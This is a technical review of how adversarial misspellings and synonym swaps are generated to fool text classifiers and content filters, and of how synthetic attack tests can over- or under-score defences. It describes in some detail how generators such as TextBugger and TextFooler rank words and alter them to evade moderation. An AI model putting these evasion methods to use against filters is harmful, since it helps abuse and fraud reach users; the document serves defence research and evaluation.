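# Synthetic and real adversarial text in the evaluation of text-robustness defences

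## How text is disguised, and how defences against it are scored

Social platforms, email providers and phone networks use text filters, programs that sort messages into harmful and harmless, to stop abuse, fraud and spam. People who send harmful messages respond by altering the spelling or wording until the filter lets them through. A perturbation is a change to the spelling or wording of a text that may mislead a model but leaves the meaning readable to people. A defence is any method meant to keep a text classifier accurate on perturbed text. Researchers need perturbed text to test defences, and they mostly generate it with a program.

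An invented abusive comment, in three versions, shows what such a program does and what a person might do instead:

- Clean text: "You are a worthless idiot and nobody wants you here."
- Perturbed by a rule: "You are a worhtless idi0t and nobody wants you here."
- Perturbed as a person might do it: "ur a w0rthlesss !d10t, no1 wants u here"

The second line is a synthetic perturbation, the output of a program that follows rules or searches for changes that fool a model. It swaps two letters in one word, puts a zero in another and leaves the rest unchanged. The third line imitates a human-written perturbation, one that a person writes, whether to evade a filter, for emphasis or in play. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) gives "!d10t" as an example of how people disguise offensive comments on social media. The imagined writer of the third line has also shortened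 several harmless words, probably out of habit. Generated misspellings may not resemble the ones people write.

### How a generator picks a word and changes it

Four generators from 2018 and 2019 appear repeatedly in this literature. Three of them, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and TextFooler, first identify the words the classifier depends on.

TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name, can do this with nothing more than the classifier's output: it submits a text and gets back a label with a confidence score. It first submits each sentence separately and drops those that do not carry the label of the whole document. Then it deletes one word at a time from the sentences that remain and records how far the confidence falls:

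importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

Suppose a filter rates the clean comment above as toxic with confidence 0.95. Removing "nobody" lowers the confidence to 0.94, removing "worthless" lowers it to 0.85, and removing "idiot" lowers it to 0.40. Each word's importance score is the drop in confidence, here 0.01, 0.10 and 0.55, so TextBugger alters "idiot" first. It makes five versions of the word, by adding a space, dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, or substituting a word of similar meaning. For "foolish", Li and colleagues list "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". TextBugger keeps the version that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word if the label has not changed. The attack fails if an automatic measure shows that the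 text's meaning is too far from the original.

The ranking does most of the work. On movie reviews, Li and colleagues found that altering a random tenth of the words changed the classifier's decision in 0.8% to 2.7% of cases. TextBugger changed it in 80% to 95% of cases while altering between 4% and 10% of the words. (In that comparison it ranked words by the model's internal gradients and not by deletion, but the idea is the same.)

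DeepWordBug, described by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, is simpler. It scores a word by replacing it with a marker for "unknown", or by comparing the classifier's output on the text leading up to the word with its output once the word is included. It then swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one, in the top-ranked words, so that "Computer" becomes "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". This worked because many classifiers of the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same unknown word, so a misspelt insult carried no more information than any other misspelt word. Newer models split an unfamiliar word into fragments, which makes the attack less effective but, as later success rates show, does not stop it.

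VIPER, from Eger and colleagues, goes through the text character by character and, with a fixed probability *p*, replaces each one with one of up to twenty look-alikes, such as accented letters or letters from other alphabets. It does not rank words or consult the classifier. Six annotators who had to type out the original sentences still got at least 93% of the characters right even at *p* = 0.8. The toxic-comment classifier held up better than the other systems in the study, losing 30% of its score on clean text only at *p* = 0.9. Choosing characters at random limits VIPER, though, because its effect on a comment can depend on which word it changes. The summed toxicity score of one short insult fell from 3.26 to 0.48 when look-alikes replaced letters in the slur, but was 3.39 when only the word "he" had changed.

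TextFooler replaces whole words instead of altering their spelling. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence, skipping function words such as "the". Starting with the most important word, it collects up to fifty near-synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech or change the meaning of the sentence too much. If any remaining candidate changes the model's label, TextFooler uses the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word. Against BERT, then a leading language model, this cut accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% with about 14% of the words replaced. The attack needed an average of 827 queries per review, each of which returned a confidence score that a spammer would not get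 when a message is blocked.

### What the scores count

Suppose a test set holds 200 harmful messages and 800 harmless ones, which may contain misspellings or playful spellings. A filter classifies all of them. A generator then perturbs the harmful messages, and the filter classifies those again.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages, clean | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| The same messages, perturbed | 108 | 92 | 200 |
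| Innocent messages | 16 | 784 | 800 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a system flags. Here it is 180 out of 200, or 90%, on clean text, and 108 out of 200, or 54%, on perturbed text. The miss rate is one minus recall, so it rises from 10% to 46%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the system flags, here 16 out of 800, or 2%. Any report should give it alongside recall, because a filter that flagged every message with a spelling mistake would have high recall on this test but would flag too many harmless messages to be useful.

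Attack success rate has a different denominator, the number of texts classified correctly before perturbation. It is the share of those texts that are misclassified afterwards. The filter classified 180 harmful messages correctly before perturbation and misclassified 72 of them afterwards, so the attack success rate is 40%. The 20 messages it missed from the start are excluded, and this example assumes that it still misses them after perturbation.

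Many papers instead report accuracy under attack, which depends heavily on which texts are counted. With the same 72 messages lost, accuracy under attack is 54% over the harmful messages alone but 89.2% over all 1,000 messages, with the innocent ones left unchanged. The accuracy over all 1,000 messages before the attack was 96.4%.

Studies also define success differently. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify items by their links as well as their text, uses the definition above. Eger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it merely lowered a comment's toxicity score, and by that measure VIPER succeeded with 24.1% of toxic comments at *p* = 0.1. Some of those comments may well have still scored above any threshold for removal.

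### The main kinds of defence

A normaliser turns perturbed text back into standard spelling before classification. Eger and colleagues tried an early one that replaces every non-standard character with the standard character it most resembles. It brought scores almost back to the clean level against VIPER's mildest setting, which uses one fixed accent mark per letter. It slightly damaged clean text, because ordinary English contains some foreign characters that the rule corrupts. Later normalisers are language models trained for the job. A normaliser can be scored separately from any classifier. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) presents a Korean dataset with separate tasks for restoring a perturbed text and for classifying it. The two scores can differ, because a normaliser could repair nearly all of a sentence and still leave the one insult in it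 garbled.

Adversarial training adds perturbed examples to a model's training data. Eger and colleagues perturbed part of their training data with VIPER, which improved most of their systems, and even random character noise helped a little. However, the model may learn only the patterns of one generator. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which covers search and reward models but not content filters, notes that adversarial training methods typically target specific attacks, and treats protection against other attacks as something to test.

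Other defences give the model information about sound, on the reasoning that a respelt insult usually still sounds like the insult. In *PHISH in MESH*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built Korean hate-speech detectors that process the sequence of speech sounds alongside the written text, and tested them with their own generator, which swaps letters for similar-sounding ones. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. With single-letter swaps at a 30% perturbation ratio, the weakest of three ordinary detectors fell from 65.0 to 52.4, while a version with sound information fell only from 74.4 to 69.9. Sound information raised the strongest detector's score by 4.6 points on unperturbed comments but by only 1.5 points at the 30% setting, so much of the benefit there had little to do with resisting perturbation.

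The newest option is to use large language models as moderators. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) observes that moderation systems increasingly depend on them in whole or in part. These models have learned a lot of playful spelling from their training text, and *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that they handle familiar swaps such as "@" for "a" well. But for most of the seven kinds of disguise in that study, detection fell as the disguise got heavier.

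*ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these approaches on 1,000 real Chinese text messages. About a quarter were harmless. The rest involved fraud, gambling or pornography, and the senders had disguised most of these.

| Approach | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, prompt only | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Same model, trained to classify | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Same, with 20,000 more synthetic examples | 80.6% | 85.1% |
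| Normaliser, then the trained classifier | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| ReCAST (learns to restore text during training, then classifies directly) | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Very large language model, prompt only | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The worst and best rows both use a language model as moderator, but the small model has nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the very large one has 1.6 trillion. Huang and colleagues regard the large one as impractical for every incoming message because of its cost, its delay and the volume of traffic. The separate normaliser also adds delay, roughly doubling the average response time from 0.67 to 1.42 seconds. On the same messages, RoCBert, a Chinese model that encodes the sound and shape of characters, reached 79.1% accuracy with about a ninetieth of the small model's parameters. The training data for the second row already contained perturbed messages,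 so that row is not an undefended baseline. Because three-quarters of the test set is harmful, the results give little indication of how many false alarms any of these systems would raise in ordinary traffic.

### The usual evaluation

Tests on real messages like these are uncommon. Usually, a researcher takes a public dataset, such as movie reviews or Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and trains a classifier with and without the defence. The researcher then perturbs the test texts with an attack toolkit, a software library of published generators, and reports accuracy before and after.

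For the Text Classification Attack Benchmark (*TCAB*), Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve generators from two toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, against three language models on six English datasets, three of sentiment and three of abuse. They attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, and in the abuse datasets only toxic ones, since few people try to make a harmless comment look toxic. This produced 1.5 million successful attacks. On Wikipedia comments, TextFooler succeeded 82% of the time, DeepWordBug 79% and VIPER 66%. TextBugger succeeded 65% of the time in TextAttack's version and 74% in OpenAttack's, so the name of a generator does not fully identify the test. On comments from news sites, DeepWordBug reached 99%.

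Some of those successes are doubtful. Asthana and colleagues had crowd workers rate 5,581 of the perturbed texts. The workers still judged about 81% of those from the abuse datasets toxic, but only about half of those from the sentiment datasets kept their original label. One generator, for example, had changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". The workers rated only the perturbed versions, so some of the mismatches may reflect original labels that they would have disputed anyway. The benchmark was designed to identify which generator had produced a text, not to score defences. Its premise was that many attackers will use whatever public code is convenient. That may be true of some attackers, but the benchmark contains no evidence for it.

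The set of generators has changed little since. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested defences with TextFooler and TextBugger on TextAttack's default settings, and noted that the library held only methods from before 2021. Measured robustness depended heavily on the generator. An undefended BERT that classified 91.5% of movie-review sentences correctly kept 6.6% accuracy under TextFooler and 28.1% under TextBugger, which correspond to attack success rates of about 93% and 69%. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, used TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, which takes its substitute words from a language model, and kept only the successful attacks. *ZeroGAR* relies mainly on text from a language model but adds TextFooler and three other generators from TextAttack.

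*RTD-Guard* (2026) also uses TextFooler, along with three other word-level generators, but leaves out character edits on the grounds that spell-checkers often catch them easily. Leaving them out is reasonable for familiar swaps, and the Algospeak results give some support for this. The choice is harder to defend for a filter that faces deliberate disguise, because the trained nine-billion-parameter classifier in the ReCAST comparison missed about a fifth of the harmful messages.

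Researchers working on other writing systems tend to write their own rules for disguising text. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) splits Chinese characters into their components or swaps in symbols from other scripts. It alters the harmful words, the surrounding words or both, and then tests language models as moderators of the altered text.

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show whether its adversarial text is real or synthetic. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built RealBench for *DETree*, a system for detecting AI-written text. The benchmark contains about 16.4 million samples and eleven types of perturbation. A program applies all of them, from synonym swaps and common misspellings to invisible spaces between letters. "Real" refers to the ways people and AI systems write together, which the benchmark also simulates automatically.

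The practice persists for good reasons. Generating attacks automatically takes little effort, even at scale. Asthana and colleagues compare their 1.5 million automatic attacks with the 5,000 human-verified ones in an earlier benchmark, Adversarial GLUE. The tests are also repeatable, since a second team can run the same one with the same code, settings and target model, though the score may overstate or understate how well a defence works against real attackers. Finally, the generator starts from the clean text, so the two versions differ only in the perturbation, and any change in the classifier's decision must come from it. Attack success rate depends on having such pairs. A fraudulent message from a phone network arrives without its clean version, so somebody has to write one, as annotators did for part of the ReCAST training data.

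## How a synthetic test can score a defence too high or too low

A synthetic test measures a defence's recall on attacks that a program generates, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the defence needs its recall on the attacks that people will send. The two figures can be far apart even if the team runs the test correctly, because the program may use some perturbations more or less often than attackers do.

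The size of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. Sort the attacks into types, such as accented letters or sound-alike spellings. For each type k, write rₖ for the defence's recall, qₖ for the type's share of the test and pₖ for its share of real attacks. The qₖ make up the perturbation mix of the test, the pₖ make up the mix in deployment, and each set adds up to 1. Then, adding up over all the types:

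recall in the test = Σ qₖ rₖ

recall in deployment = Σ pₖ rₖ

error of the test = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) rₖ

If the error is positive, the test score is too high. This is sampling bias, and it comes from the generator's rules. Someone who writes five rules for accents and one for repeated letters has chosen a sample, probably without thinking of it as one.

The differences qₖ − pₖ add up to zero, so a defence with the same recall on every type would get an accurate score from any mix, however unrealistic. The error becomes large only when the mix is wrong and the defence also has much higher recall on some types than on others.

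### Two defences that change places

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Type of perturbation | Share of test | Share of real attacks | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accents | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Random typos | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Repeats and capitals | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Sound-alikes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| **Recall in the test** | | | 0.88 | 0.665 |
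| **Recall in deployment** | | | 0.629 | 0.835 |

Defence A might be a normaliser that its developers tuned on the same generator. Its test score is 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.88, with nothing from sound-alikes because the generator makes none. Its deployment score is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.629. The test score is therefore 0.251 too high for A and, by the same calculation, 0.17 too low for B. A buyer who relies on the test will pick A, which would miss 371 of every 1,000 real attacks, compared with 165 for B.

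Recall can be at least this uneven in practice. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, tried a published defence that uses word frequencies to spot substituted words and undo them. They tested it on altered versions of hateful and offensive tweets that had already fooled a classifier. It restored 85% of those from TextFooler and 88% of those from PWWS, both of which swap in synonyms. Of those from DeepWordBug, which changes letters, it restored 6% at a lighter setting and 1% at a heavier one. The defence was designed for word swaps, so its failure on misspellings isn't surprising, but a test using only TextFooler and PWWS would not have revealed it.

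Two reasonable-looking tests can also rank the same two real defences in opposite orders if they use different attacks. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared SMART and FreeLB, two training methods meant to make a language model more robust, on five general language tasks. With the same underlying model, SMART was more accurate on synonym swaps (62.9% against 52.0%) and typos (58.0% against 53.2%). FreeLB was much more accurate (66.9% against 39.3%) on sentences from expert-written templates that test whether a model understands negation and the order of events. None of these texts is harmful and negation is not a way of disguising text, so the result does not apply directly to content filters.

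### Types that the test leaves out

In the invented example, the table includes A's recall on sound-alikes, but the evaluator who ran the test would not have that figure. The evaluator might know from a sample of blocked messages that 40% of real attacks are sound-alikes, but not what share of them A catches. The measured types contribute 0.049 + 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.449 to A's recall in deployment. Sound-alikes contribute between 0, if A catches none, and 0.40, if it catches them all. The evaluator can therefore conclude only that A's recall in deployment lies between 0.449 and 0.849.

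The width of that range equals the unmeasured types' share of real attacks, so generating another million accents and typos would not narrow it. B's range is 0.475 to 0.875, which overlaps A's almost entirely, so the ranking is open on this evidence. B leads by 0.026 on the measured types, but A would overtake it if A's recall on sound-alikes were more than 0.065 higher than B's. A fairly small sample of real sound-alikes would narrow the range a lot. If A flagged 45 out of 100, the usual 95% margin of error would put its recall on them between about 0.35 and 0.55, and its overall recall between about 0.59 and 0.67, taking the other figures as exact.

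If a published score comes without shares for each type of adversarial text, readers cannot reweight it or tell how much of the real traffic it leaves out.

### Harder and easier attacks of the same type

The error formula takes for granted that a generated typo and a real typo are equally hard for the defence. If they are not, write sₖ for recall on generated attacks of type k and keep rₖ for recall on real ones. The error becomes

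Σ (qₖ − pₖ) sₖ + Σ pₖ (sₖ − rₖ)

and the sum on the right remains even when the test has exactly the right mix. It could have either sign. Generated misspellings may differ in form from the ones people write, which the next section takes up. A generator that searches can also make its attacks harder than real ones, since it keeps whichever version of a word does most damage to this particular classifier.

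Scoring a defence on the worst variant of each text gives a much lower result than averaging over all the variants. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) made at least 100 variants of each text at each level of perturbation and calculated both average and worst-case scores. In one comparison, a classifier that got 95.3% of unperturbed texts right got 84.5% of the lightly perturbed variants right on average, but it got every variant right for only 13.5% of the texts. Probability accounts for a gap of this kind, since a filter that catches each variant 98% of the time, independently, will catch all of 100 variants only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

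Most published robustness figures are worst-case, as the same paper points out. They measure whether some variant of a message would get through. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it estimates recall on the attacks a system will meet only if senders keep trying variants until one works. If a sender disguises a message once and posts it, the average is the better guide.

The search also relies on confidence scores, which a blocked sender does not see. Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore reran five published generators with access only to the classifier's decision. TextFooler succeeded 12.5% of the time on Wikipedia comments, compared with 82% on Wikipedia comments in the TCAB benchmark, where it had access to the scores. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including which comments they attacked, so the missing scores may not explain the whole drop. DeepWordBug's success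 rate fell less, from 79% in TCAB to between 36% and 58%, depending on its setting. So giving generators confidence scores can change both how dangerous they all look and which one looks most dangerous.

In the same experiments, none of the published generators fooled a spam classifier on more than 2.2% of emails. This could mean that the classifier is robust, or equally that the generators are bad at disguising long emails (the ones in these datasets run to about 300 words). An attack success rate near zero is therefore not enough to show that a defence is strong, because a weak attack can produce the same result.

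### Attacks that are no longer harmful

The arithmetic so far treats every attack in the test as harmful, but a generator can also produce invalid attacks, whose harmful meaning no longer reaches the reader. For example, if it replaces the insult in "You are a worthless idiot" with an obscure word that nobody takes as an insult, the sentence becomes odd but harmless. A filter is right to let it through, but the test counts a miss because the perturbed text keeps the label of the clean text.

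Let v be the share of invalid attacks in the test, r the recall on the valid ones and f the share of the invalid ones that the filter flags:

test score = (1 − v) r + v f

In another invented case, 30% of the attacks are invalid, true recall is 0.85 and the filter flags 20% of the invalid attacks. The test score is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.655, almost 20 points too low. Many of the attacks counted as missed are harmless texts that the filter correctly ignored.

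A synthetic test can also score a defence too high. Suppose a different filter has the same true recall but reacts to any strange-looking text, and flags 95% of the invalid attacks. Its score is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.88, slightly above its true recall, because its false alarms count as detections. Knowing v alone is therefore not enough to correct a score. With a score of 0.655 and 30% invalid attacks, true recall could be anywhere from 0.51 (if the filter flags every invalid attack) to 0.94 (if it flags none). The evaluator has to know which attacks are invalid and score the valid ones separately.

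Invalid attacks are a bigger problem in tests that keep only successful attacks. In the first case above, the filter lets through 345 of every 1,000 attacks, of which 240 are invalid and 105 are real misses. So 70% of the "successful" attacks are invalid, compared with 30% of all attacks. TCAB and the test by Tuck and Verma keep only the successes. Most research on validity also asks people about successful attacks, so its percentages describe those attacks and not everything a generator produces.

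### How often word substitution destroys the meaning

The largest survey of this kind is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They ran nine word-substitution generators against classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative, then showed 378 people a sample of the successful attacks mixed with untouched reviews. All the texts were at most 50 words long. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the attacked reviews and 88.78% of the untouched ones.

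The paper concludes that people would put 28.14% of the attacked texts in a different class from the original. That overstates the generators' effect, because people also disagreed with the label on 11% of unaltered reviews. The generators account for the remaining 17 points. The share of invalid texts needed to produce that difference depends on how those texts read. It is about 22% if each one reads as clearly the opposite of the original, and about 44% if they read as neither positive nor negative, so that people guess. These are rough calculations from the published averages, but they suggest that the example's 30% is plausible for successful word substitutions.

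The generators included in the average also differ widely. For BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. For TextFooler they did so 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered text. This is mildly reassuring, because many defence papers rely on TextFooler.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports a worse result for TextFooler. Judges rated how far they agreed that its changes preserved the meaning of a review, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the paper's minimum of 4 for an acceptable attack. GeneticAttack, an older synonym-swapping program, averaged 2.70. In one case TextFooler changed praise for a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a remark about a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

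The two results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive. Scoring a classifier depends on whether the label still applies, so the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues comes closer to measuring v, while the ratings in the 2020 study measure something stricter.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter TextFooler. They used human judgements to choose how similar a replacement word and the resulting sentence had to be to the originals, and added a grammar checker. Judges now rated the changes at about 4 on average. Attack success collapsed:

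| Texts | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |

An evaluator would conclude that the classifier, an ordinary BERT model, was almost defenceless from the middle column but fairly robust to synonyms from the right-hand one. Neither column quite shows its true robustness. The stricter thresholds probably reject many acceptable replacements along with the bad ones, so the fall of more than 70 points probably overstates the share of invalid attacks. Most of the fall comes from the required similarity between words. When the researchers dropped that requirement alone, attack success on Yelp rose back to 74.6%, whereas dropping the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

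They also found that loose standards had misled people about which attack was stronger. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler accepted looser synonyms. When both attacks had to meet the same standards, GeneticAttack had the higher success rate, at 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose thresholds and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. A high success rate in a paper on a new generator may only mean that the generator has looser limits on changing the meaning.

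In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed crowd workers TextFooler's output beside the original, with the changed words coloured, and asked them to rate how close the two versions were, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average rating was 2.82 for 1,800 business reviews and 2.94 for 603 film reviews. Workers gave a 4 or 5 to about a quarter of the business reviews and a third of the film reviews. Changes to names did the most harm, as when "china", in a sentence about imports, became "porcelain".

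These ratings can warn of poor quality but can't supply a value for v. Nobody asked the workers whether the original label still applied, and the question would have made little sense for the business reviews, where the classifier under attack predicted the reviewer's gender. The workers also disagreed a lot. When three of them rated the same business review, they were unanimous only 7% of the time. Tonni and colleagues lowered the average rating from 2.82 to 2.54 by forbidding three kinds of odd replacement. However, they reran only the 449 worst cases and kept the new version only where its rating was better, so the average could not have gone up.

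### Misspellings and harmful text

Content filters mostly face misspelt abuse and fraud rather than reviews altered with synonyms. There is less evidence on this kind of text, and the findings conflict.

*Adversarial GLUE* is usually cited for the claim in its abstract that around 90% of generated attacks are invalid, but the filtering figures in its appendix do not support this. Wang and colleagues first used automatic filters to remove attacks that fooled one model but not two others, or that changed more than 15% of the words. Neither filter checks whether the text kept its meaning. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and an attack survived if at least four of them chose the original label. In the sentiment task, the automatic filters removed 78% of the word-level attacks and the workers removed another 12%.

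The more telling figure is the share that the workers rejected of the attacks that reached them. It follows from the published filter rates:

| Task | Typos (TextBugger) | Synonyms (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the film review positive? | 22% | 63% |
| Does one sentence imply the other? (MNLI) | 35% | 78% |
| Does one sentence imply the other? (RTE) | 26% | 57% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 54% | 75% |
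| Are the two questions equivalent? | 45% | 71% |

Workers rejected fewer typos than synonyms in every task. People can usually read through a light misspelling, but they can't recover the original word from a wrong one. Some of the rejections reflect ordinary disagreement rather than damage by the generator, since even on clean text the workers' majority vote matched the label only 85% to 95% of the time. That disagreement affects the figures for both typos and synonyms.

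This filtering also changed the mix of perturbations. Typos survived more often, so they make up 37% of the word-level attacks in the finished benchmark, while substitutions chosen by a language model make up 13%. Wang and colleagues had wanted the different attacks to carry similar weight. Benchmark designers should still remove invalid attacks, but they should recompute the mix afterwards.

The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues reports much lower validity for all types of attack, including typos. Its annotators judged only 31.5% of typo attacks valid, along with 20.0% of synonym attacks and 25.5% of attacks that used a language model to pick replacements. This may be because there was no 15% limit on how much a generator could change, and because the annotators seem to have applied a strict standard. One of the paper's examples of an invalid attack is a TextBugger version of a positive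 film review with seven misspelt words, including "grwat lezps of fith". Most readers would still recognise the review as positive, which would make the attack valid for testing a filter, so the 31.5% is probably too low for that purpose.

For the 2022 paper, three annotators compared 100 pairs of original and attacked harmful text per generator and task, and scored how much of the harmful meaning was left, from 0 (none) to 2 (all of it). The table shows their average scores beside the sentiment results from the 378-person survey. ROCKET is a simple generator that Chen and colleagues modelled partly on disguises they had seen from real users.

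| Generator | Sentiment label kept | Fake reviews (0–2) | Toxic text (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (words) | 85.9% | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS (words) | 74.8% | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| SememePSO (words) | 63.5% | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 71.1% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter (letters) | not tested | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, heavier (letters) | not tested | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET (mainly letters) | not tested | 1.78 | 1.98 |

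TextFooler did well on sentiment but not on abuse. Its toxic texts averaged 0.87, so at most 44% of them can have received full marks. This is probably because abuse often depends on a single word that a near-synonym can't replace. PWWS turned a crude complaint about a toaster into "I was all over the bally topographic because the wassailer have breast". Attacks that change letters did better, though DeepWordBug at its heavier setting could ruin a text too.

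This seems to conflict with TCAB, where crowd workers still judged about 81% of the attacked abuse toxic. The TCAB attacks included misspellings, and the workers saw each text alone, so a comment that had lost one of its three insults would still have counted as toxic. Generators working without confidence scores may also change more words before they succeed, or give up. It isn't clear which of these matters most. An evaluator who needs v for a particular test would do better to have people label a few hundred of that test's attacks than to use a percentage from any of these studies.

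### Whether an attack has to be subtle

Several of these studies also measured whether readers noticed the tampering. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21.43% of the untouched ones. The paper treats this as a failure of the attacks, and much of the field takes the same view. For example, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice an adversarial change. The idea comes from research on images, where an attacker can alter pixels too slightly for anyone to see.

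Chen and colleagues objected that this misdescribes real attackers, who want to get past the filter and get their message across. Someone who sends "!d10t" to a stranger does not mind if the stranger notices the odd spelling, because the insult is still understood. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked success, preserved meaning and a low number of queries as an attacker's main goals, and small changes and good grammar as secondary ones.

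They seem right about abuse, and the case is even clearer for some other harms. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents, who know that someone has altered the file but don't care because they want its contents. The argument is weaker when readers have to believe the message. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fake news story that a generator had filled with names like "Donald Hobo". Such a story might pass a detector, but readers wouldn't believe it. Even so, senders had visibly disguised most of the fraud and gambling texts in ReCAST's test set, so some fraudsters evidently accept being less convincing.

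An evaluator can ask people different questions depending on the harm. For an abuse filter, it is enough to ask whether the text is still abusive. For a phishing filter, the evaluator should also ask whether a recipient might act on it. An attack does not belong in the test if people answer no to a relevant question, but looking strange is not a reason to exclude it.

Generators mostly enforce subtlety with automatic limits on similarity or on the number of edits, and these limits can make a score too high or too low. They let through fluent sentences that have lost their harmful meaning, which usually makes recall look too low. They also exclude conspicuous attacks that anyone can read, so the test omits a type of attack that may be common in deployment. The number of edits is an especially poor guide to whether an attack keeps its meaning. On tweets, ROCKET's attacks differed from the originals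 by more than 1,000 characters on average, mostly additions, and TextFooler's by 11. Yet ROCKET's attacks kept nearly all of their toxic meaning (1.98 out of 2 across both toxic datasets), while TextFooler's kept less than half.

Dyrmishi and colleagues left misspellings out of their survey, partly because spell-checkers can reverse them, as *RTD-Guard* also argues, and partly because people notice them easily. The second reason does not apply when testing an abuse filter.

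## Checking generated misspellings against those people write

The simplest way to see whether a generator's misspellings resemble real ones is to search for them in text that people wrote. The generator's coverage is the share of its misspellings that appear in that text.

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked misspellings generated by TextBugger, VIPER and DeepWordBug against those people write. They did this to make the case for their own generator, ANTHRO, which only uses spellings found in people's writing.

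### How ANTHRO collects its spellings

Le and colleagues searched 18 million texts for words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters, and extracted more than 600,000 human-written perturbations.

To compare sounds, they modified Soundex, an old method for matching surnames in historical records. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, giving similar sounds such as "b", "f", "p" and "v" the same digit. The modified version treats look-alike characters as the letters they stand for, so "@" counts as "a" and "1" as "l". It can also keep more than one letter from the start of the word, which separates words that begin with different sounds. The second filter is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one word into another.

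*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) describes a later database that works the same way and holds over two million spellings under some 400,000 sound codes. Their example, "republicans", has the code RE4425 when two letters are kept. The table shows what happens to two spellings from that example and to "rwpublicans", which they list as a typical TextBugger output.

| Spelling | Same sound code? | Edits | Kept if the limit is 1 | Kept if the limit is 3 |
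|---|---|---|---|---|
| repubLIEcans | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| republic@@ns | Yes | 2 | No | Yes |
| rwpublicans | No, it starts with RW | 1 | No | No |

The extra "E" and the two "@" signs count as vowels, so they don't change the phonetic code, and capitals don't count as edits. The database's default limit is 3 edits. "Rwpublicans" fails the sound comparison, although somebody has probably typed it by accident because "w" is next to "e" on the keyboard.

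The filters also accept words that are not perturbations. In the same example, "thee" has the same code as "the". By the same rules, "dirt" matches "dirty" and is one edit away. Le and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that they have no automatic way to tell whether two spellings mean the same thing, and that they use edit distance as a proxy. The 600,000 are therefore better treated as candidates, some of which will be accidental typos or different words. The filters also exclude some real perturbations. "Phat" sounds like "fat" but starts with a different letter, and a code word that replaces the original shares neither its sound nor its spelling.

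### How many generated misspellings turned up

| Generator | Coverage on Reddit | Coverage in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

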